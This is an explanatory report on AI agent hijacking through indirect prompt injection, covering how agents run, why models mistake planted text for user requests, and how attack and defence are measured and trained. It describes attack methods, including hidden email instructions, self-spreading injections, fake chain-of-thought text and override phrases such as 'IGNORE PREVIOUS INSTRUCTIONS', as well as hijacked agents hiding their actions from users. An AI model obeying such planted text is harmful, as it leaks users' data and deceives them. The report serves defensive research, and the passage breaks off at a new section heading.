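# Will Attacks on AI Agents Outpace Defences? Forecasting Agent Hijacking as Autonomy Grows

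## What is agent hijacking, and why are AI agents open to it?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. In agent hijacking, an outsider attacks the agent by writing instructions into material it reads, such as a web page, an email or a file. The agent finds the instructions while working and takes an action that the outsider chose and the user did not want. The attacker doesn't need a password or direct access to the user's computer.

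Security researchers call planting such instructions indirect prompt injection. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces hijacking to an old problem, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted outside data. An injection counts as a hijacking only if it succeeds, and many fail.

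Companies are giving agents more tools, more memory and longer tasks. It is not yet clear whether this will help attackers more than defenders, and answering that question first requires understanding how an agent runs.

### The agent loop

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) explains in detail how that loop works in Codex, the company's coding agent. The loop has two parts, the model and an ordinary program around it, which engineers call the harness.

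Suppose a programmer asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces the project. The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of what the agent may do on this computer, and finally the programmer's request. Software then turns the prompt into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word, and the model produces new tokens in response. These form either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to print the README.

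The model cannot run the command, so the harness runs it, adds the file's contents to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model, which produces the next request. The cycle repeats until the model produces a closing message for the user with no tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that point.

Each new prompt begins with the previous one, so text that enters at the third step is still part of the input at the thirtieth, unless the prompt grows too long and the harness replaces it with a condensed version. The harness also adds the README regardless of who wrote it. If a stranger contributed a paragraph to that file, it is now in the prompt, a few lines below the programmer's request.

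### Why the model follows the wrong text

Developers label the parts of a prompt because some deserve more weight than others. Codex's prompts use the roles system, developer, user and assistant, in descending order of priority. Agents also need a label for tool output, which the model should treat as information rather than as instructions.

However, the labels are part of the same stream of tokens as everything else. Models are trained to give them weight, but no separate mechanism checks that they do. In *Explaining prompt injection*, the trade journalist Luis Rijo (2026) describes the limit of this training: "Ranking is a preference, not a partition." David C (2025), of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model has no internal category for data or instructions, because it only predicts the next token from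 the text so far. He calls the result an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a deputy is a program with privileges that an attacker lacks, and a confused deputy uses them on the attacker's behalf.

That argument rules out a guarantee, but a model could still go wrong very rarely, so it matters what models do with the labels. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the boundary inside the models. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels, then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which label surrounded a passage. Since the words never changed, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label.

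Then they gave the models text that real users had written, but labelled it as tool output. An agent that reads a web page containing injected instructions is in roughly the same position. Based on the models' internal state, the classifier gave "user" a probability of 76% to 88% across four models, and "tool" at most 20%. The style of the text therefore affected the internal state more than the label did.

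The same measurement predicted how often attacks succeeded. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a secret file. The success rate rose from 2% when the planted command registered least as user text inside the model to 70% when it registered most. The four models were mid-sized, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the finding may not fully apply to the largest commercial systems.

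A model can resist a planted command because it identifies the command as coming from a web page, in which case the wording hardly matters, or because the command resembles attacks from its training. A test made up of familiar attacks can't distinguish the two. Only a model that tracks the source has much protection against an attack that nobody has tried before, and Ye and colleagues conclude that current models rely on resemblance to attacks from training.

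### An inbox summary that goes wrong

For example, a user makes a harmless request for a summary of their unread email. The agent has one tool that reads the mailbox and another that sends messages, which the user switched on weeks ago so that the agent could draft and send replies.

The model's first output is a call to the reading tool. The harness fetches twelve messages and adds them to the prompt. Eleven are ordinary. The twelfth looks like a parcel notice, but it contains a paragraph addressed to the assistant, in white text on a white background below the tracking number. According to this paragraph, the user also wants all messages from the bank forwarded to an archive address, and the summary doesn't need to mention the forwarding.

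The model now has to continue a text that contains one real request from the user and one passage that sounds like another. Often it will write only the summary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. But the model may call the sending tool. Nothing in the basic loop stops it, because the call has the right format and the user granted the permission. The harness then sends the messages and adds a confirmation to the prompt, and the model writes the summary.

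An attack can harm the user even if nothing leaves the mailbox. In one of the competition's scenarios, a fake marketing email tells the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal list of emails and misses the deadline.

An agent that only summarises emails can ignore any instructions in them, but an agent that answers emails has to act on some of what they ask for. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to respond to the emails that came in overnight, one of which misleads the agent into finding bank statements and sharing them with the sender. A colleague's request for the latest sales figures and a stranger's request for bank statements have the same form, so the agent can tell them apart only by knowing what the user would want. OpenAI therefore advises people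 to give agents specific tasks and to avoid orders like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed".

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The parcel notice is an indirect injection, because the attacker never uses the agent and the victim is someone else who does. In a direct injection, the attacker types into the application. A direct injection made the problem public in September 2022, when Riley Goodside, a data scientist, instructed OpenAI's GPT-3 model to translate a text from English to French. The text included an instruction to ignore the directions above and produce "Haha pwned!!", and the model did so.

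The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the flaw "prompt injection". Willison was concerned less with the trick itself than with how developers were building products, joining their own instructions to text from strangers in a single string and sending it to the model. Within days people were using the same trick to make a recruitment startup's Twitter bot post threats. According to Rijo, the company Preamble had already reported the flaw privately to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection".

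Jailbreaking is a different attack from prompt injection, although many people use the terms interchangeably, which Willison (2024) objected to. Under Willison's definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, a jailbreak tries to get past the model's own safety filters, while a prompt injection attacks an application built on the model and works only if someone has combined trusted and untrusted text. A person who coaxes a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon has jailbroken it without using any third party's text.

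A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model do something it should refuse to do for anyone, whereas a hijacked agent often does something ordinary, such as forwarding an email, that would be fine if the user had asked for it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore gives limited protection against hijacking. Attackers can also combine the two techniques by putting jailbreak text inside a web page.

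Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) were the first to work out the indirect form at length, in *Not what you've signed up for*, published in February 2023. They pointed out that once a model retrieves documents on its own, anyone who can get a document retrieved can try to steer the model. They compared processing such a document to running a stranger's program. They attacked Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser, by placing invisible instructions on the page. They found that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed in a jailbreak but went along with one that arrived through a page.

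For email, they built a mock assistant. A planted message led it to look through the user's address book and forward the same message, so that the next assistant to read it could do the same. The message spread like a computer worm but was written in plain English. The mailbox was simulated and its content prepared in advance, so the demonstration showed that the attack could work, but not how often it would.

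### What the attacker controls, sees and wants

Security engineers describe an attack with a threat model, which states the attacker's powers and aims. In agent hijacking, the attacker controls some untrusted content, meaning anything the agent reads that an outsider could have written or altered. The attacker does not control the model, the harness or the user's request. Greshake and colleagues note that an attacker can get the content to an agent by publishing a page and pushing it up the search rankings, adding text to a public code repository, sending an email, or tricking users into pasting the text in themselves.

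Studies differ more in how much the attacker can see, and this affects their results. A criminal who sends out a thousand emails usually knows little about the agents that will read them. Dziemian and colleagues showed their contestants the whole conversation up to the planted text, the exact action to trigger, and the tools the agent had used so far. They therefore treat their results as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn. That is reasonable given how much the contestants knew. But the contestants had only one passage and one turn, and could not build on the agent's response, whereas a real attacker can follow one email with another.

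OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* breaks an attack into a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that does damage in the wrong context. The parcel notice was a source and the sending tool was a sink. CAISI's test tasks, which illustrate the range of sinks, include passing on a two-factor login code, downloading and running a malicious program, and sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user is due to meet that day. The attacker usually also wants to hide the attack from the user. Agents keep logs of their tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues argue that these are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, so the attack normally stays hidden if the agent's final message shows no trace of it.

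### Three measures of autonomy

OpenAI warned in 2025 that the risks grow as AI systems get access to more sensitive data and take on "more initiative and longer tasks". These changes are easier to reason about as three quantities than as "autonomy", the word people tend to use for all of them.

An agent's tools and permissions determine what it can do if hijacked. David C's rule is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. One tool that can send money adds more risk than ten that look up the weather, so the number of tools is a poor measure of the danger. Limits can also differ between tools. Codex confines its built-in command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but Bolin notes that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

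An injection can outlast a session if the agent has memory that carries over to the next one. Within a session, the growing prompt serves as the agent's memory. To remember anything afterwards, the agent needs tools that write notes and read them back. Greshake and colleagues gave their mock assistant a simple version of these tools, and an injection made the assistant save part of the attack as a note. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to recall their last conversation. It then read the note and was compromised again.

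Researchers measure the length of a task, or its task horizon, by the time a skilled person would need to complete it, however fast the agent works. Longer tasks generally involve more tool calls, more outside text in the prompt, and more steps between human checks.

The three don't have to increase together. A coding agent might do the equivalent of a week's work inside a sandbox with no network connection, while an email assistant that does only tiny jobs can write to anyone.

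## How would we know whether attack or defence is ahead?

More tools, lasting memory and longer tasks could each help an attacker in a different way, so we need a common measure to tell which side is gaining. Scholars of international security use one called the offense-defense balance, which informally means the relative ease of attacking and defending. They developed it mainly to compare eras of military technology, and their attempts to define it precisely ran into problems that also arise with AI agents.

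### From armies to software

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis split the idea of an offence-defence balance into two questions: whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on attack, and whether striking first gives an advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) recount in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that most later writers kept only the question about spending. That question suits agent hijacking, because someone with an email assistant can hardly strike first at an unknown sender.

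In 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann expressed the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes a $3 million army to defeat a $1 million one, the ratio is 3 to 1, and a higher ratio means that attacking is harder. For agents, the first cost would be what an attacker spends on writing and testing injections until one works, and the second would be what developers and users spend on stopping them.

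A cost ratio leaves out what each side stands to gain. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) compares benefit minus cost for the attacker with benefit minus cost for the defender. Its main example is Stuxnet, the malware the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. Slayton estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, largely because they needed intelligence on how the plant ran its centrifuges, and that it set the nuclear programme back by less than three months. By this estimate, the defence had the advantage on cost alone. But both sides valued the programme far above what they spent, so a determined attacker could still find such an operation worthwhile.

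Slayton attributes much of the attackers' apparent advantage in computing to their simpler goals and to poor management by defenders. Both sides find the work easier as their skills improve and harder as the operation becomes more complex. An injection that makes an agent forward any email it can find has a simple goal, but changing the account number on a particular invoice without the accounts department noticing requires knowing how that company pays its bills. Slayton concludes that people can assess the balance only for specific operations between specific adversaries. Andrew Lohn notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that scholars lean towards offence on the general question but have no consensus.

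### What happens when both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe show why the balance between attack and defence can shift even when both sides keep spending in the same proportion. If $3 million defeats $1 million, $6 million may not defeat $2 million. For example, if a country can afford a wall along only half its border, an invader can go round it. With twice the money, the country can wall off the whole border, so the second half of the wall is worth far more than the first.

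Their computing example concerns zero days, software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a program contains N flaws. Both sides search at random, each unit of effort finds one flaw, and the defender repairs everything it finds. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to have this many usable ones:

A × (N − D) / N

The fraction is the chance that the defender missed any given flaw. If there are ten flaws and each side finds two, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable flaws. The figure rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, falls back to 1.6 at eight each, and reaches zero at ten each. Matched increases in spending therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later.

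Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this rise and fall wherever four conditions hold. First, the defender can stop an attack at any one point by covering that point fully. Second, the defender can cover every point with enough money. Third, a defender with less money leaves gaps that the attacker can exploit. Fourth, the attack as a whole fails only if it fails at every point.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. A ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, partly because they would get in each other's way. Suppose an attacker fires A missiles and the ship spreads D interceptors evenly among them. Each interceptor destroys its missile with probability P, and a missile that survives hits the ship with probability Q. The expected number of hits is Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A). Doubling both A and D leaves the exponent unchanged and doubles the expected hits, so the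 attacker keeps gaining as both sides spend more.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing and other attacks that deceive people to future work, but hijacking resembles phishing at least as much as it resembles a software flaw. Their zero-day model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the contest. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, object that real systems usually keep changing and that even repairs can introduce flaws. The assumption is even weaker for agents, because attackers can use a practically unlimited number of sentences, which developers can't repair as they would a software flaw. Training an agent against one sentence makes it and similar ones less likely to work, but the findings of Ye and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar wording may still work.

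The model also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. This is probably false for agents, because developers can run the same kinds of automated search as attackers, and some attacks work on many models. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that overlap between the two sides' discoveries favours the defender, who is then more likely to have dealt with a flaw before the attacker uses it.

Full coverage is more plausible for an agent's tools than for the text it reads. An agent has a limited number of tools that can send data or spend money, and a developer can review them all. But if 1% of planted messages get past screening, ten times as many messages mean ten times as many hijackings, even if the developer pays for ten times as much screening.

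All of this assumes that defenders spend the money. Murphy and Stone argue that many companies don't, citing a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. This may be less of a problem for agents, since a developer that hosts a model can improve it for every customer at once, although the customer still decides which tools to connect.

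### One attempt or a hundred

Most tests of agents report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the agent carry out the attacker's action. An attacker who can try again cares more about success within k attempts, the chance that at least one of k attempts on the same scenario works. If every attempt has the same probability p of succeeding, whatever happened before, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so success within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

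We can check this formula against results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The security company Gray Swan tested the model with attacks that expert contestants had refined against leading models in a public arena, using a subset that had worked on several of those models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Anthropic reported the benchmark in two versions, one with indirect injections only and one that added direct injections and jailbreaks. The Decoder doesn't specify which version its figures come from, so they may not measure hijacking alone.

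Willison reproduced Anthropic's chart, which includes two rival models. The table shows the measured rates next to the rates the formula predicts from the first column.

| Model | 1 attempt | Within 10, measured | Within 10, predicted | Within 100, measured | Within 100, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% | over 99.9% |
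| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% | over 99.9% |

The formula overestimates every time, most likely because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. An average of 4.7% could mean that attacks succeed about one time in 21 in every scenario, or that they succeed often in some scenarios and almost never in others. In the second case, repeated attempts soon succeed in the weak scenarios, and further attempts add little. Suppose that attacks never succeed in 37% of scenarios and succeed on 7.5% of attempts in the other 63%. The predicted rates are then 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured.

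That doesn't prove that any scenario is immune. One that fails once in 10,000 attempts would usually withstand a hundred, just as an immune one would. A vulnerable scenario could also appear immune if the attempts were similar, as they may have been, because withstanding one would make it likely to withstand the next.

The gap between the formula's prediction and the measured success rate was even wider in Anthropic's tests with an adaptive attacker, which revises the attack after seeing how the defence responds. In coding tasks without extended thinking, the attacker succeeded against Opus 4.5 0.7% of the time on one attempt and 17.5% of the time within 200 attempts, where the formula predicts about 75%. An attacker that learns should do better than the formula predicts, because its attempts should improve. Differences between scenarios apparently mattered more than the learning. The results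 contradict the assumption in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model that each extra unit of effort finds as much as the last.

Persistence helps an attacker less as failures accumulate. On the simple calculation above, a weak scenario takes about 13 attempts on average to break. An attacker who has already failed 20 times is probably facing a resistant one, and the chance that the next attempt works has dropped from 4.7% to about 2%, so it makes sense to try another target. Sending 100 messages to 100 different agents would hijack about five of them, so the single-attempt rate is what matters to a criminal who will take any victim. A spy after one particular company depends instead on the success rate over many attempts, because sending all 100 messages to one agent would have a 63% chance of hijacking it.

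A defence can lower an attacker's success rate on a single attempt without lowering it over many attempts. Anthropic tested added safeguards on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, operating a computer with extended thinking. The adaptive attacker's success rate fell from 14.2% to 9.1% on one attempt but rose from 85.7% to 92.9% within 200 attempts. The rise may be chance, since all the 200-attempt percentages in that test are multiples of one fourteenth. That suggests about 14 scenarios, in which case the attacker succeeding in one more scenario would account for the rise. Still, the safeguards gave no visible protection against an attacker with 200 attempts.

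Companies are hard to compare on this measure. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.2 did not show how attack success changed over repeated attempts, and that Google published only relative improvements for Gemini 3. Single-attempt attack success rates have since become very low for some models, such as 0.2% for Claude Opus 5 on another benchmark, according to *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026).

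### The price of a success

Cost per successful attack is the measure closest to Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c / p on average. At a 4.7% success rate, an attacker needs about 21 attempts on average, so at one cent per attempt a hijacking costs about 21 cents, plus the cost of designing the attack.

The cost of an attack also affects whether anyone attempts it. Murphy and Stone describe a simple economic rule under which criminals stop when another dollar spent on attacks brings in less than a dollar. An attempt is profitable only if its success rate times the expected takings from a success exceeds its cost. They add that a shortage of skilled attackers and the fear of arrest keep attacks below the level this rule predicts, and that AI will make attacks cheaper.

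The cost per successful attack can fall even while agents become harder to hijack. If the success rate drops to a tenth, but automation cuts the cost of each attempt to a twentieth, a successful attack costs half as much as before.

When every attempt fails, a test can give only a minimum for the effort a successful attack takes. Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to hijack an agent failed. By a standard statistical rule, if each attempt had the same chance of success, that chance was very probably below 1 in 2,000. Willison cautioned that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through, and the failure of weaker attempts doesn't rule that out.

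### From success rates to losses

None of these yardsticks takes account of how often agents meet an attack or how much harm follows. Hijacks per agent, the average number that one agent suffers in a year, covers the frequency. Total loss covers the harm as well:

expected yearly loss = exposure × share of content carrying an attack × success rate × damage per success

Exposure is the number of items of untrusted content, such as emails, web pages and files, that agents read in a year. The share carrying an attack is the fraction of those items that contain instructions planted for an agent. Multiplying the two gives the number of attacks that agents read. The success rate is the fraction of those attacks that end in a hijacking, and damage per success is the average loss from one hijacking, including cleanup costs.

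The success rate has to describe agents with their normal safeguards. In a browser test by Anthropic, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 by itself and 1.4% succeeded with new safeguards, so the formula should use 1.4%. Even that may be too high for the average real attack, because the test used techniques that Anthropic already knew were effective.

Damage has to be measured as an average rather than a typical value. If 999 hijackings cost $10 each and one costs $1 million, the average is about $1,010, and almost all of it comes from a single case that a survey of ordinary incidents could easily miss.

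The formula is true by definition, so it predicts nothing by itself. The factors also affect each other. A lower success rate makes attacks less profitable, so criminals may send fewer. People may also respond by letting their agents read and do more, which raises exposure and damage.

In the following invented example, agents become five times harder to hijack while people use far more of them and trust them with more.

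| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in use | 1 million | 10 million |
| Items each agent reads | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Share carrying an attack | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Success per attempt | 5% | 1% |
| Cost of one attempt | 10 cents | 1 cent |
| Damage per success | $200 | $500 |
| Cost per successful attack | $2 | $1 |
| Hijacks per agent | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Total hijacks | 5,000 | 20,000 |
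| Total loss | $1 million | $10 million |

A developer could point to the lower success rate of attacks, and an individual user to their lower risk of being hijacked, and both would be right that things had improved. But an insurer would see ten times the losses, and a criminal would pay half as much for each successful attack.

### When attacks outpace defences

Loss divided by exposure is a better test than total loss or the success rate alone. It is the average loss for each item of untrusted content that an agent reads, which equals the product of the last three factors in the formula. Total loss can rise just because people use agents more, even if defences are no worse. The success rate leaves out the number of attacks and the damage they do.

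From here on, we say that attacks outpace defences over a given period if loss per item rises, and that defences outpace attacks if it falls. We measure this loss on agents in ordinary use with their normal safeguards. In the invented example, loss per item halves from 0.01 cents to 0.005 cents, so defences outpace attacks even though total loss rises tenfold. Total loss needs its own forecast because hijacking can become a bigger problem for society while each use of an agent becomes safer.

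Losses are hard to observe, so a second test measures only how much an attack costs. By this test, attackers gain a technical advantage if an adaptive attacker spends less to hijack a current agent than a similar attacker spent a year earlier to hijack an agent of that time. If no prices are available, the success rate within a fixed number of attempts can be used instead, as long as researchers use the same tasks in both years and the best attack methods of each year. If the two tests disagree, loss per item takes priority, because users lose very little when an attacker cheaply hijacks an agent that can do no damage.

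## Are models becoming harder to hijack?

The leading models of 2026 are much harder to hijack with familiar attacks than the leading models of 2025 were. Whether they also resist untried attacks depends partly on how developers improved them. Developers train each model to ignore planted instructions, and they use other models to check what it reads and tries to do.

### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

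In 2024 OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy, a method that trains a model to rank the parts of its prompt by their labels, with tool results lowest. If two parts conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranking one.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI teaches this through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In one exercise, a high-ranking message tells the model never to reveal a PIN, a lower-ranking message tries to extract it, and a program checks the answer for the PIN. In the exercises for agents, the lower-ranking text is a tool result containing a planted instruction, and the model scores well if it ignores that instruction and finishes the user's task.

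Preference training uses pairs of answers instead of scores. In SecAlign, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues published in 2025, each example has a prompt containing an injection, one answer that does what the user asked, and one that obeys the injection. Training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. Dziemian and colleagues included Meta's SecAlign-70B, an open model of this type, in their competition, where open models were generally easier to hijack than Claude or GPT.

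Both methods depend on the attacks in the training examples. Wallace and colleagues point out that a model can quickly overfit to a limited set, which means that it learns the patterns in those attacks and remains vulnerable to others. For example, GPT-5.1 had been trained on the instruction hierarchy, but an attack called fake chain of thought succeeded against it more than 95% of the time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a summary of the same research. A chain of thought is the working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. The attacker plants text that imitates this working, so that the model mistakes the attacker's conclusion for its own. That fits the finding of Ye and colleagues that the style of a text can affect a model more than its label does.

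### Training against an automated attacker

Human testers can't write enough varied attacks to fill a training set, so developers have begun to automate the work. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind continuously ran adaptive attacks against successive versions of its Gemini models. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its Atlas browser agent (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

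GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a much larger project of this kind. It is a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models while they trained to resist it, an arrangement known as self-play. Wallace and colleagues describe each round as follows:

1. The training program picks an ordinary task, such as fixing a bug, and one of several defender models to carry it out.
2. It picks a place for the attack, such as one search result or the body of one email, and a goal, such as posting a secret key to an outside website.
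3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what the defender did and revises the attack. It submits a final version when it is satisfied or runs out of time.
4. Automatic checks give GPT-Red no reward if the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing text that a real outsider couldn't reach.
5. The defender continues its task with the final attack in place.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender does what the attacker wanted. The defender earns one for resisting and completing the original task.
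7. Training updates both models.

The defender has to complete the task because otherwise it could learn to resist hijacking by refusing everything, which would make it useless. Using several defenders keeps the attacks varied. When OpenAI trained GPT-Red against only one defender, the attacks often settled into a narrow class. Early in training, GPT-Red wrote crude commands such as "IGNORE PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS". Later it produced a fake search result with imitation reasoning about an invented company policy, followed by a command to send out private data. The defender treated the reasoning as its own and ran the command.

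The training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which comes in versions called Sol, Terra and Luna. Fake chain-of-thought attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against Sol, and GPT-Red's direct injections as a whole succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Indirect injections, the kind that hijack agents, succeeded more often: 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after more training of the same kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, which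 means 0.21% succeeded, down from 3.77% against Sol.

Both models had trained on attacks from the same family of attackers, so we would expect them to do well on this test. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 on material kept out of training. It trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out whole sets of tasks, including all those involving coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks on these tests, and 89% on one of them. The training carried over to unfamiliar material, but a substantial share of the strongest attacks still worked. Mistakes in the automatic grading may account for some of the failures.

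A model can also appear robust because it has become less willing to use its tools or follow legitimate instructions. OpenAI checked for this and found that the model's normal capabilities were unaffected.

### Screening what an agent reads and does

Developers also use separate models to catch the injections that training misses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company's most capable model when it came out in September, describes two such checks. Probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. A probe is usually a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A second classifier examines the tool calls the model proposes and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic calls the combination "auto mode". To get an agent to forward someone's bank emails, an attacker would have to write text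 that the probes miss, persuade the model to obey it, and get the resulting call past the second classifier.

Google also combines adversarial training, which it used for Gemini 2.5, with separate models that detect malicious instructions. But in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026), Adam Gavish of its security team warns against treating indirect prompt injection as a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

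Anthropic tested auto mode on agents that operate a web browser, with ten attack attempts in each of 110 scenarios. Without either check, attacks succeeded on 6.04% of attempts against Fable 5, 2.64% against Fable 5.1, 2.09% against Opus 5 and 0.28% against Sonnet 5. With both checks on, one of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5 and none succeeded against the other three.

Those results are strong, but the attackers had developed their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the test didn't measure how well auto mode resists attacks designed specifically to get past it. The checks are AI models and can make mistakes, unlike limits that ordinary software enforces.

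Screening for one danger can also make another worse. Anthropic has other classifiers that screen for requests related to hacking or biological weapons. When one is triggered, an older Claude model answers in place of Fable 5.1. In the browser test without auto mode, the older model answered in only 16% of attempts, but it was the model hijacked in 21 of the 29 successful attacks.

### What happened when 464 people attacked 13 models

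Developers' tests measure how well a model resists the attacks they thought of. The security company Gray Swan gathered a wider range of attacks through a three-week public competition in late 2025, which offered $40,000 in prizes. The UK and US government AI institutes and several AI companies helped design the competition.

Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The agent used tools such as a shop's ordering system in 18 of the 41 scenarios, wrote code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots in 8. In one coding scenario, the user asked the agent to fix a bug and the attacker tried to make it insert a backdoor, a hidden way into the software. The published success rates exclude four scenarios from a trial round.

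To make the comparison fair, the organisers hid the models' names from the contestants and switched off the extra screening that some companies apply. They also ran most models without extended thinking, because some models didn't have it. Contestants chose their own targets, but most models still faced between 130 and 160 people.

Contestants' success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded at least once in every scenario they tried against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 13 of 37 against Opus 4.5. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so contestants did not appear to be running out of attacks that worked.

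These rates understate how often the agents were hijacked, because in most scenarios an attack counted as successful only if it was also concealed. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked whether its final message revealed the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action on about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, the published 0.5% and a concealment rate of 23.7% imply that it took the harmful action on about 2% of attempts. The higher figures are the relevant ones here, because this report's definition of hijacking doesn't require concealment.

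Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts against agents using tools, 3.13% against agents operating a computer and 2.51% against coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from records of real coding sessions, may resemble the models' safety training more closely than the others. If so, part of the resistance comes from that similarity, and agents may be easier to hijack when a company puts them to a new use.

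### Does greater capability make a model more resistant?

If greater capability made models harder to hijack, the problem would shrink as AI advanced, even without special training. Dziemian and colleagues tested this by comparing how often attacks on each model succeeded with the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so more capable models tended to be slightly harder to hijack. Capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in attack success rates. With so few models, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 30% of the time even if there were no relationship (p = 0.3).

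Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. A company's training methods seem to matter more for resisting attacks than the general ability of its models.

Within a single company's range, more capable models looked harder to hijack in 2025. Attackers succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against the more capable Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. But some 2026 results don't fit this pattern. In Anthropic's browser test, Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 5 or either Fable model with the checks off. Among the versions of GPT-5.6, Sol scored highest on a demanding test of medical work and Luna lowest, but GPT-Red hijacked Sol most often and Luna least often.

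The differences within GPT-5.6 are small, and Fable 5.1's browser results are distorted because older models sometimes replace it. Excluding those attempts, about 0.9% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1, compared with 0.28% against Sonnet 5. That gap comes from only eight successful attacks on Fable 5.1 and three on Sonnet 5, so it may be chance. These results provide little evidence that greater capability makes models more vulnerable, but developers can't rely on it to protect them either.

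### Attacks that work on many models

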